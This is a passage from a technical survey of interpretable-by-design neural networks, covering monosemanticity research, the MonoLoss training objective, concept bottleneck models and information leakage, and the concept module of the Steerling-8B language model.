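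Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to their paper that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly show only whether it has one meaning when strongly active. They had hoped that such a neuron would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least when someone optimises for strong activations to have one meaning. Training can then satisfy the objective by moving a neuron's other meanings to its weak activations, where a judge who reads only the top examples won't find them.

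Ordinary benchmarks can miss differences like this too. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes an experiment that used a linear map to connect the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another. Performance dropped more when early SoLU layers fed into later GeLU layers than when early GeLU layers fed into later SoLU layers. This suggests that the two kinds of layers differ in what they can represent, although the difference did not show up easily on downstream tasks.

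The Anthropic researchers eventually gave up trying to design language models without superposition. According to Bricken and colleagues, they had expected such a model to perform much worse but be easy to interpret, yet their model with one active neuron at a time was not easy to interpret.

### Toy models that reach a different solution

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, made neurons more monosemantic in a different way, by changing which solution training reached. They generated 512 features, each on 1/64 of the time, and compressed them into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection. A network with 1,024 ReLU neurons then had to recover the features. Since the true features were known, the researchers could switch them on one at a time and score each neuron directly:

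r = response to the neuron's strongest feature / sum of its responses to all features

A neuron counted as monosemantic if r was above 0.999. If it responded to one feature with 1 and to five others with 0.1 each, r would be 1/1.5, or 0.67. The score therefore counts weak responses, unlike a judge who looks only at the top examples. It uses the activations that the output layer receives, with no LayerNorm in between. However, it would not detect cases where several unrelated features together activate a neuron that none of them activates alone.

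Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and five had two. Since this solution had the same loss as the more polysemantic ones, an inductive bias in the training procedure must have determined which one each network reached.

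The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias is a number added to a neuron's input before the ReLU, and a negative one keeps weak inputs from activating the neuron. In this task, weak inputs usually come from interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with all biases near −1. At first no neuron was active and the loss provided no gradient, so they gradually moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to activate. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, without increasing the loss. An L1 penalty on the activations could make networks about as monosemantic, but with a slightly higher loss on the task.

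A small group of polysemantic neurons remained, each responding to most of the features. Networks with 64 input numbers had 65 of these neurons, and networks with 32 had 33. Together the neurons computed a nearly linear function that raised every output slightly, so the group was simple to explain even though its individual neurons looked uninterpretable.

These networks had more neurons than features, which probably isn't true of language models. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation that wider layers need by removing connections at random, but performance fell too much. They trained with squared error, which does not favour ambiguous neurons in the way that the usual language-model loss can. They also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results. The survey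 *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) leaves open whether designers should encourage monosemanticity, because studies disagree about whether it helps or hurts performance.

### Later designs

Some recent designs change what a neuron computes. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, used a quarter of each feedforward layer for units that compute "A and B" as A·B, or "A and not B" as A·(1 − B), where A and B are learned quantities between 0 and 1. A 125-million-parameter model with these units predicted text almost exactly as well as an ordinary one but did worse on a test of grammar.

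Each of these units can in principle be read as a logical statement, but beyond the first layer B mostly stayed close to 0.5, which turns both formulas into roughly A/2. Fewer than ten units in the whole model clearly used both parts. The training task determined how much the network used the logic that the architecture made available. On a task where this kind of logic helps, deciding whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones, the share of units using both parts jumped from under 1% to about 48% just as the network learned the task.

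Oskin then added units that track whether a feature occurred in the last few tokens, and the model with these units kept more of its logic during training. Some units, for example, were active on comparatives and made the word "than" more likely. Readable units like these made up only a few percent of the network. A version of the original design with only logical units became unstable and failed to train.

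Neurons may also become more readable as a by-product of making a model more efficient. A mixture-of-experts model divides a feedforward layer into many smaller networks, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared such models with ordinary ones, using 12 models and 58 concepts. Single neurons in the experts predicted the concepts better, and the advantage was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts per token. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because Herbst and colleagues tested each one only on the tokens it received and then used the best expert for each concept. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) describes a model designed to have readable neurons, with ReLU experts and a router that takes the sparsity of their activations into account.

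Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to a single neuron and removes the activation function altogether. For each token, a gating network selects eight neurons from a large pool and gives each a weight g. (A layer can run several such selections in parallel.) For an input z, the output is

Σ gᵢ (aᵢ · z) bᵢ, summed over the selected neurons

where aᵢ is the direction that neuron i reads from and bᵢ the direction it writes to. Once the gate has chosen, the layer is just a linear map. Neurons outside the selection contribute exactly zero, so they can't carry small values for a later LayerNorm to enlarge, as they can with SoLU.

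The design was competitive with ordinary and mixture-of-experts layers given the same amount of computation. Adding an activation function raised its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

Schug studied interpretability only in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories, and treated the whole weighted selection of neurons as the unit of analysis. Similar selections often had related uses. The selection for "dog" resembled those for other animals, but the nearest matches for "wore" seemed unrelated. Schug also replaced the selections in prompts such as "The turtle was" with those from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the predictions moderately towards the adjective that usually went with the other noun, which shows that the selections carry some of the model's knowledge.

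These tests don't show whether each neuron has a single meaning, and the design doesn't require it to, because the gate can select the same neuron in unrelated contexts.

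## MonoLoss: a monosemanticity score used as a training loss

The methods described so far reward independence or sparsity in the hope that this will produce readable units. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a measure of monosemanticity into the loss. The measure, MonoScore, comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025), which used it only to evaluate units after training. It applies to vision models and measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to each other.

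### The score and the loss

MonoScore relies on an image encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. Two pictures count as similar if their lists point in similar directions. The encoder's weights are frozen, so training can't raise the score by changing them. After rescaling a unit's activations a to run from 0 to 1, the score is

MonoScore = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ, summed over all pairs of different pictures n and m

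where s is the similarity of the two pictures. A pair therefore counts for more if both pictures strongly activate the unit. (The formula printed in the original paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but a rarely active unit could then never score close to 1, as some of the reported units do.)

Take two pictures of bears, with a similarity of 0.9, and a plate of food that has a similarity of 0.1 with each bear:

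| Unit | MonoScore |
|---|---|
| Equally active on all three | (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.37 |
| Fully active on the bears, a tenth as active on the food | 0.92 / 1.2 = 0.77 |
| Active only on the bears | 0.9 |
| A copy of the bears-only unit | 0.9 |

The second unit loses points for its weak response to food. A judge who reads only the strongest examples would miss that response. MonoScore rates each unit separately, so the copy scores as well as the original even though it adds nothing.

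Computing the score from its definition is slow, since 65,536 pictures form about 2.1 billion pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found a shortcut that needs only three running totals for each unit:

u = Σ aₙ, v = Σ aₙ², w = Σ aₙhₙ

where hₙ is the encoder's list of numbers for picture n, scaled to length 1. Squaring a sum produces every product of two of its terms, so each pair appears twice and each picture also appears once with itself:

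‖w‖² = v + 2 Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ

u² = v + 2 Σ aₙaₘ

Subtracting v from both and dividing gives

MonoScore = (‖w‖² − v) / (u² − v)

For the first unit in the table, u and v are both 3 and ‖w‖² is 5.2, so the score is 2.2/6, or 0.37 as before. For 65,536 pictures, the shortcut cut the computation from 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds. This makes it cheap enough to use in training:

loss = usual loss + λ × (1 − average MonoScore of the active units in the batch)

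The extra term lengthened one pass through the training data from 6.81 to 7.08 seconds. With the pairwise method, the same pass took almost 19 minutes.

### Higher scores and purer latents

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained four types of sparse autoencoder on features from three vision models, using two datasets. Adding MonoLoss raised MonoScore in 23 of the 24 combinations. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on features from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, MonoScore rose from 0.361 to 0.514, while the share of variance explained (R²) fell only slightly, from 0.786 to 0.781.

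The main independent check was *class purity*. For each latent, this is the share of the pictures activating it that belong to their most common class in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The loss did not use these labels, and purity rose in all 12 combinations of design and vision model. The largest gain, from 0.152 to 0.723, came with a vision model trained on class labels, whose features were probably easy to divide by class. For BatchTopK on CLIP, purity rose from 0.144 to 0.462.

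Purity detects latents that activate indiscriminately, which MonoScore can miss. Before MonoLoss was added, the older ReLU design had a slightly higher MonoScore on CLIP features than BatchTopK, but its purity was only 0.002. A latent active on every ImageNet picture would have a purity of 0.001, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

However, neither measure penalises a unit for failing to respond to pictures it should. The researchers also applied MonoLoss while fine-tuning image classifiers. In a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, one unit was active on only 73 pictures, and the examples shown are all horses. A unit of the same rank trained without MonoLoss was active on 2,837 pictures of frogs, ships, aeroplanes and other objects. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues present this as evidence of selectivity. But CIFAR-10 has 1,000 horses in its test set alone, so the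 unit must be inactive on over 90% of them. It resembles the "starts with S" latent that did not activate on "short", but it misses a much larger share of its category. Other units may cover the remaining horses, but labelling this one "horse" would be badly misleading.

### Other ways to raise the score

Because the loss averages only over active latents, training can also improve it by switching off the worst ones. If four latents score 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, silencing the last two raises the average from 0.6 to 0.9. Something like this happened at high values of λ. On features from SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP, nearly 40% of the latents dropped to a score of zero at the highest λ. This can't explain the main gains in MonoScore, which are averaged over all latents, including silent ones. The purity figures, however, leave out silent latents.

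Fine-tuning produced a clearer case of gaming the score. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues applied MonoLoss directly to the classifiers' existing features, the models overfitted to a fixed subset of pictures that kept the score high. The researchers avoided this by adding a linear layer before the final classification step and applying the loss there. The largest accuracy gain they report, 0.6 percentage points for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, appeared only at the highest λ. The three lower values gave slightly worse accuracy than no MonoLoss.

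The added term doesn't discourage duplicate latents either, though the rest of the loss does to some extent, because an autoencoder that can use only a few latents per picture wastes capacity if two of them encode the same thing. Pach and colleagues compared the 16 pictures that most strongly activated each latent in an ordinary autoencoder with about 12,000 latents. Only 20 of about 75 million pairs of latents shared most of their pictures. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report no such test for MonoLoss. Two of the twelve BatchTopK latents in their appendix respond to jellyfish, which may be a harmless split into finer concepts.

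One remedy would be to penalise correlation between latents as well, as DIP-VAE did for a different purpose. This would discourage copies, because a unit and its copy are perfectly correlated. Decorrelation alone wouldn't give each unit a single meaning, since even fully independent units can each mix several factors. Using both penalties would address copies and mixed meanings, but not the missing horses.

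### Does the score match human judgement?

The score depends heavily on the encoder used to compute it. When Pach and colleagues scored the same raw CLIP neurons with two encoders, the average was 0.01 with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trace such differences to the geometry of the encoders. CLIP's lists of numbers point in broadly similar directions, so two pictures have an average similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.07 for DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. A unit that activated at random would therefore score about 0.5 with CLIP.

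Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues don't name the encoder that scored their autoencoders. If it was the same model whose features the autoencoder decomposed, the loss rewarded latents that responded to tight clusters of images in that model's own representation, whether or not a person would see what the images have in common. They also fine-tuned two models, including CLIP, using a frozen copy of CLIP as the scorer. They acknowledge that the score depends on the encoder's quality and suggest combining several encoders in future.

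There is decent evidence that MonoScore tracks human judgement for units that were not trained on it. Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Over 1,000 such comparisons, the majority of three annotators agreed with MonoScore 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two units' DINOv2 scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.5. But the annotators saw only these top images, and nobody has done the most important follow-up, which is to repeat the study with units trained on MonoLoss.

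Filus and Pokuciński also found a link between MonoScore and the units' function. They trained a classifier on an autoencoder's latents, switched off the latent most relevant to a class, and measured the drop in accuracy for that class. The correlation between average MonoScore and this drop was 0.72 across 18 autoencoders on CLIP features, and 0.88 on DINOv3 features. Sparser autoencoders tended to have both higher scores and bigger drops, so sparsity may explain part of the correlation.

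They also propose a score that needs no encoder. For the pictures that activate a given latent, it measures how much their full sets of active latents overlap. On CLIP features, this score predicted the drop slightly better than MonoScore did, with a correlation of 0.78. As a training loss, though, it would reward duplicate latents. For example, two pictures that activate {bear, snow} and {bear, river} share one latent out of three, but if the model had a second bear latent, they would share two out of four.

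### Training with labels

*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) introduces *guided sparse autoencoders*, which use labels to specify what some of the latents should mean. The autoencoder reserves a latent for each labelled concept, and an extra training loss pushes this latent towards 1 when the concept is present and towards 0 when it is absent. Unlike MonoLoss, this loss penalises a "horse" latent for every horse it misses. It also does not reward duplicate latents, since each concept has a single reserved latent.

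Härle and colleagues applied this to language models, using concepts such as toxicity, writing style and private personal attributes. Guided latents were more monosemantic and steered the models' output more precisely, with less loss of quality. To measure monosemanticity, they introduced the *Feature Monosemanticity Score* (FMS), which is high if a single latent predicts a concept well, removing it hurts the prediction, and adding other latents barely helps. Since guided training uses the same kind of labels as the score, it has a built-in advantage on FMS. Steering is a more independent check, because the training loss didn't reward it. The drawback of guided training is that someone has to choose a concept and label examples of it first, whereas MonoLoss can work on latents for concepts that nobody has named.

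### Testing the scores on annotated pictures

Labels can also be kept for evaluation. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes (the CUB data set) and everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object (COCO). For each concept, their *matching score* picks up to three latents and uses the F1 measure to compare the pictures that activate any of them with the pictures that people labelled with that concept. F1 falls if the latents respond to the wrong pictures or miss the right ones. The horse unit from CIFAR-10 would have an F1 of at most about 0.14 on the 1,000 test horses, even if it responded only to horses.

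A second score, TAPAScore, tests whether the matched latents respond to the concept itself. Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. For example, a bird's breast changes from plain to spotted, or an umbrella disappears from a street. People checked many of the edits, including all the edits to everyday scenes. The matched latents should switch on when their concept appears and off when it disappears. If they switch on in 40% of pairs and off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.7.

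Klotz and colleagues then ran a random-baseline test, comparing trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations:

| Score | Separates trained autoencoders from both baselines? |
|---|---|
| MonoScore | Barely, on either data set |
| FMS | On COCO but not on CUB |
| Matching score | Yes |
| TAPAScore | Yes, with both baselines near zero |

Klotz and colleagues averaged MonoScore over all latents, though they point out that it was designed to rate single units. This may help explain its weak result, but it does not defend MonoLoss, which also optimises an average over units. On the bird photographs, the weak separation may also partly reflect the data, since even randomly chosen birds have fairly similar encoder representations. The benchmark gives reason to doubt MonoScore as a training target, but it did not include autoencoders trained with MonoLoss, so it does not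 show that their latents are bad.

The two scores that passed don't always agree. For TopK autoencoders on CLIP features of the birds, larger dictionaries improved the matching score, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. A good match can also mislead. Klotz and colleagues matched one latent to the label "sports ball", but the four pictures that activated it most strongly were all of tennis, and one contained no visible ball. Tennis pictures resemble each other, so such a latent could also have a high MonoScore. Removing the ball from a picture and leaving the court in place would show whether the latent responds to the ball or the court.

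## Concept bottleneck models: what labelled units carry besides their label

Guided sparse autoencoders reserve some of their latents for labelled concepts, while a *concept bottleneck model* has to make its whole prediction from labelled units. Labels solve the problem that the disentangling autoencoders could not, because they specify the factors in advance, and a rotated set of units would not match them. But a unit that carries its labelled concept may also carry other information.

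### Two stages and two losses

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) studies networks with two parts. The first part, g, takes an input x, such as a knee x-ray, and predicts a list of concepts ĉ, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second part, f, receives only ĉ and predicts the target y, here the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who disagrees with the model about a bone spur can overwrite its value in ĉ and see how the predicted severity changes.

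Training uses two losses. The concept loss measures how far ĉ is from the true concept labels c, and the task loss measures how far the final prediction is from y. There are three ways to combine them:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once, using task loss + λ × concept loss.

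Only joint training lets the task loss influence the concept units. Koh and colleagues compared all three with an ordinary network on knee x-rays, with 10 clinical concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour:

| Training | Error in x-ray grade (scale of 0–3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
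| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The method did well on both of the scores it was trained to improve. The bottleneck didn't hurt task performance on the x-rays, and it lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points on the birds. The concept predictions were good too, with an average error of about 3% on the birds, compared with 9% for linear classifiers that predicted the same concepts from the ordinary network's activations.

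### The parity experiment

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a concept bottleneck model to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only the concepts "is 4" and "is 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the right answer for both concepts was always "no", which gave no information about parity. Half the digits were odd, so the model should have scored 50%. It scored 69%, even though they used sequential training, which fits g without the task labels.

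The model could do this because g outputs soft scores between 0 and 1, not plain yes-or-no answers. These invented scores show how it might work:

| Digit | "Is 4" | "Is 5" | Rounded | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.03 | no, no | odd |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.01 | no, no | odd |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.18 | no, no | odd |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.06 | no, no | even |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | no, no | even |

Every score is well below 0.5, so g gets every concept right. But f can get every parity right by learning the rule "odd if either score is above 0.1". Information that a concept unit carries beyond its label is called *concept leakage*.

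*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric explanation. A simple concept classifier scores an input by its distance from a boundary, and those distances preserve some of the layout of the data. In the parity experiment, the "is 4" score roughly followed the direction in which the pictures vary most, and that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

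Leakage is a by-product of sequential training, but joint training rewards it. Suppose g raises its "is 4" score from 0.01 to 0.11 on odd digits only. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, this adds about 0.05 to the average concept loss. But f can then infer parity from the score, which can cut the task loss from 0.69 (ln 2) to almost nothing. The change therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 13. A smaller gap between the scores would raise the concept loss even less.

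Leaking extra information through the labelled units improves accuracy most when the labels omit something the task needs. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the target was whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the model had labels and units for only two. When those two agree, which happens half the time, they determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third, so the best possible accuracy from the two labelled concepts alone is 75%. Jointly trained models scored above 90%. A spare unit added for the missing concept did not reliably learn it, and the labelled units still leaked.

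### Measuring leakage

The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, say that a unit leaks information about the task if

I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

so that the predicted concept reveals more about the target than the true concept does. Their score is the difference divided by the entropy of y, with negative values set to zero. In the parity task the true concepts never vary, so they carry no information about y, and anything the predicted ones carry is leakage. A similar score covers what units reveal about each other's concepts.

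In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) prefer I(y; ĉ | c), the information about the target y that the predicted concepts add once the true ones are known. This avoids a problem with the first definition, where the information about the target that a unit loses by predicting its concept badly can cancel out the information it leaks. Both quantities are hard to estimate. They estimate theirs by comparing two classifiers, one that sees ĉ and one that doesn't, and some of their estimates were negative, although the true value cannot be.

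A cruder measure needs only accuracies. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy achievable from the true concepts, 0)

One experiment used small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with eight concepts such as "tops", which covers both T-shirts and pullovers. A classifier given only the true concepts can reach at most 60% accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91%, so Λ, the difference, was 31 points. Λ can't detect leakage when the true concepts allow perfect accuracy, as they do for the full set of bird attributes, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same labels.

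### Correcting a concept by hand

Correcting a model's predicted concepts usually improves its final predictions. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two predicted concepts per x-ray with the true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the concepts with their true values made the predictions slightly worse.

In the invented digit example, if someone corrects the 7's "is 4" score from 0.11 to 0, f will call the digit even, because the correction removes the information about parity that the score carried. In the clothing experiment, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 91% to the 60% ceiling as the researchers corrected more concepts.

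Parisini and colleagues show that the usual scores don't reveal this. They trained two models on pictures of 3D shapes, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Both predicted the concepts and the target perfectly. When the researchers set every concept to its true value, the first model still had perfect accuracy, but the second dropped to about 33%. The true concepts were enough to solve the task, but the second model's f had learned to rely on something else.

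A drop like this is good evidence of leakage, but a model that passes the test may still leak. Parisini and colleagues point out that some designs respond well to corrections even though they leak heavily.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. In Lockhart and colleagues' version of the parity task, this cut accuracy from 67% to about 50%, as it should. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes lower predictive performance as a drawback of rounding. In Kalampalikis and colleagues' tests, two designs with such hard concepts got 67% and 71% of the birds right, compared with 74% for the ordinary soft model.

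Rounding also discards real uncertainty about a concept. Lockhart and colleagues made a data set in which one class consisted of points whose concept was impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept helped identify the class. Hard (rounded) concepts gave 52% accuracy. They then ran g many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each answer and averaged the results. A score that varies between 0.08 and 0.11 rounds to 0 every time, which removes any extra information carried by its exact value. When the concept is uncertain, the score falls on both sides of 0.5, so the average is intermediate. Accuracy rose to 95% on this data set and stayed at 50% on the parity task.

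Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even hard concepts can carry more information than people expect. They defined meaningless concepts by dividing the space of digit images at random, and 100 of these predicted parity with 78% accuracy when hard and 92% when soft. High accuracy through a bottleneck is therefore poor evidence that the concepts are relevant to the task. The 78% need not involve leakage as formally defined, because the true labels of random concepts also carry information about the image.

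Another remedy is to penalise the extra information directly. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a loss that pulls each unit towards 3 when its concept is present and −3 when it is absent, whatever else is in the picture. They also add random noise to the units, which drowns out small differences. One of their tests asked for the shape of an object in a rendered scene, using labels only for other properties, such as its size. The researchers then checked whether the units also carried information about the colours of the floor and walls:

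| Penalty | Leftover information about the colours | Accuracy on shape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 100% |
| Low | 2.5% | 100% |
| Medium | 0.2% | 32.2% |
| High | 0.0% | 30.1% |

Models with hard concepts scored about 30% on this task, so that is roughly the accuracy the labelled concepts allow. The low penalty removed most of the information about the colours, which makes the problem look nearly solved if you read only the middle column. But the units must still have leaked the shape itself, because accuracy stayed at 100%.

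The penalty had less effect on real photographs. In a test with small pictures of animals and vehicles, its highest setting reduced the leftover information only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Accuracy on the birds fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. Concept accuracy barely changed in either case.

Designers can also add a *side channel*, which carries the extra information from the input to f without passing through the concepts. Koh and colleagues had already warned that the side channel may carry information about a concept that someone is trying to correct. It can also make the concepts irrelevant. Kalampalikis and colleagues therefore switch the channel off at random during training, so that f has to learn to use the concepts as well. They also connect each class only to the concepts an expert considers relevant to it. On the clothing pictures, these restricted connections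 alone lowered accuracy to 57%, below the ceiling, even without rounding. Adding the side channel raised it to 92%, about the same as an ordinary network.

The researchers estimate how much of such a model's predictive power comes from its concepts and aim for more than half. Models with a higher share gained more from corrections.

### Removing leakage or containing it

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the original concept bottleneck design never had a bottleneck. The concept loss requires each unit to contain all the information about its concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information too. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly. They interpret the lower task accuracy of their own models as evidence that the predictions depend less on hidden information, not as a defect.

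*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) accepts that leakage happens but rejects the goal of eliminating it. Labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need, so real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. With an incomplete set, a model without leakage can't be accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it supplies what the labels lack and stays separate from the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects a concept. To encourage this, he adds a loss that measures the model's task error after every concept has been set to its true value.

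He tested this on the birds with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A model with 500 unlabelled units beside the 22 labelled ones reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without them. It predicted the concepts about equally well, and its accuracy still improved when someone corrected those predictions. Several leaky models trained without the extra loss hardly responded to corrections.

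The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In this model, separate units can hold most of the leaked information, and Almudévar and colleagues propose adding an unlabelled unit for it in future work. Both sides would object to the model Parisini and colleagues describe, which recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy. If the unit for tumour grade also carries information suggesting that the cancer has spread, a doctor who corrects the grade unknowingly deletes that information.

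They still disagree about how useful a partial explanation is. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that an incomplete set of concepts can't fully explain any model's predictions. That seems wrong for hard concepts, because a user can trace every prediction, including mistakes, to the concepts that produced it. With 500 unlabelled units, the user can't tell which predictions depended on those units.

A leaky model's good response to corrections is not independent evidence that it is interpretable if its training loss included performance after corrections. Parisini and colleagues found one way training could produce this response in *concept embedding models*, which represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and whose training includes corrections. A correction selects the vector that matches the concept's true value. On two of five data sets, that vector carried more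 information about the target than the other one did, so a correction could improve the prediction by supplying this extra information, regardless of what the concept itself contributed.

Espinosa Zarlenga ran one check that the loss did not directly reward. For each bird species, he compared the five units with the largest weights in the leaky model and in the model without the extra units. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two runs of the model without extra units that used different seeds. Without the extra loss, only 2.0 were the same. This is decent evidence that the leaky model uses the labelled concepts in a similar way. It doesn't show how much those concepts matter overall, because hundreds of unlabelled units with small weights could together outweigh the top five.

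## Steerling-8B: a language model trained through labelled concepts

Most concept bottleneck models classify pictures using no more than a few hundred labelled concepts. The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 labelled concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Almost everything known about how well it works comes from Guide Labs, mainly from the technical report that Madsen and colleagues published in June 2026.

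Madsen and colleagues list several smaller predecessors. One classifies reviews and news stories using concepts that ChatGPT proposed. Backpack language models give each token several "sense vectors" instead of named concepts. PRISM builds each prediction from a mixture of learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples.

### Labelling over a trillion tokens

Training this kind of model requires concept labels for the training text, far more than people could write by hand. Guide Labs therefore built an automatic pipeline called Atlas, which has three stages:

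1. Tag a sample of text. Guide Labs cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them a few sentences long. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model, tagged each chunk with short phrases for its topic, purpose, tone and so on. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. Turn the tags into concepts. An algorithm grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters. Mistral rated how coherent each cluster was, and Guide Labs discarded about 17,000. Mistral then named and described the rest, and merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts, such as "gradient descent optimization" and "Mediterranean cuisine". Some 130 labels for tone and other properties came from fixed lists.
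3. Label everything. A smaller network learned to predict the concepts from a chunk's text and then labelled 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

The labels are fairly noisy. Mistral gave the smaller network's predictions on new text an average rating of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. A 3 means the concept is moderately present, and a 2 means it is only tangentially related. People gave ratings about 0.4 higher in similar checks on the first two stages. Each label also applies to a whole chunk, so it doesn't show which words express the concept.

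### The concept module

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means that training hides random tokens and the model learns to fill them in. Its 32 transformer layers produce a hidden state h at each position, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model computes a score for every possible token, called a *logit*, directly from h. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

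- k̂ is the contribution of the *known* concepts. A small network gives each labelled concept an activation between 0 and 1, which multiplies a learned vector for that concept.
- û is the contribution of 101,196 *unknown* concepts, which work the same way but have no labels.
- ε is the residual, which is whatever remains of h.

In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position. The logit for a token y is the product of h with that token's vector W, so it splits in the same way:

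logit = k̂·W + û·W + ε·W

Take an invented example with only two coordinates, where h is (2, 1) and the vector W for the token "soil" is (1, 2). The logit is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, which might split like this:

| Part | Activation × vector | Share of h | Share of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "gardening" | 0.8 × (1, 1) | (0.8, 0.8) | 2.4 |
| Known concept "football" | 0.1 × (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 |
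| An unknown concept | 0.5 × (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Residual | | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| Total | | (2, 1) | 4.0 |

The split is exact, but it would be exact for any vectors, so its exactness is no evidence that the concepts mean anything. If the "gardening" vector were the meaningless (−1, 0.5), it would contribute 0 to the logit, the residual would grow to (1.7, 0.7) and contribute 3.1, and the total would still be 4. The residual always makes up the difference, so in normal use the module doesn't change the model's predictions.

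*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had described an earlier version of the module without a residual, so every prediction had to pass through concepts. Madsen and colleagues tested this version on a smaller model and found that it hurt performance. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense where guessing scores 25%, was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. They kept the residual but randomly switched off parts of it during training so that the model would rely on it less.

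### What the losses reward

Training minimises the sum of four losses, with equal weights:

- The language-modelling loss measures how well the model fills in hidden tokens.
- The concept loss compares the known activations with the chunk's labels. Since the labels don't show where a concept appears, the module combines its activations at the hidden positions into the probability that it appears at least once. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78.
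- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to match whatever the correct known concepts would leave unexplained. This shrinks the residual.
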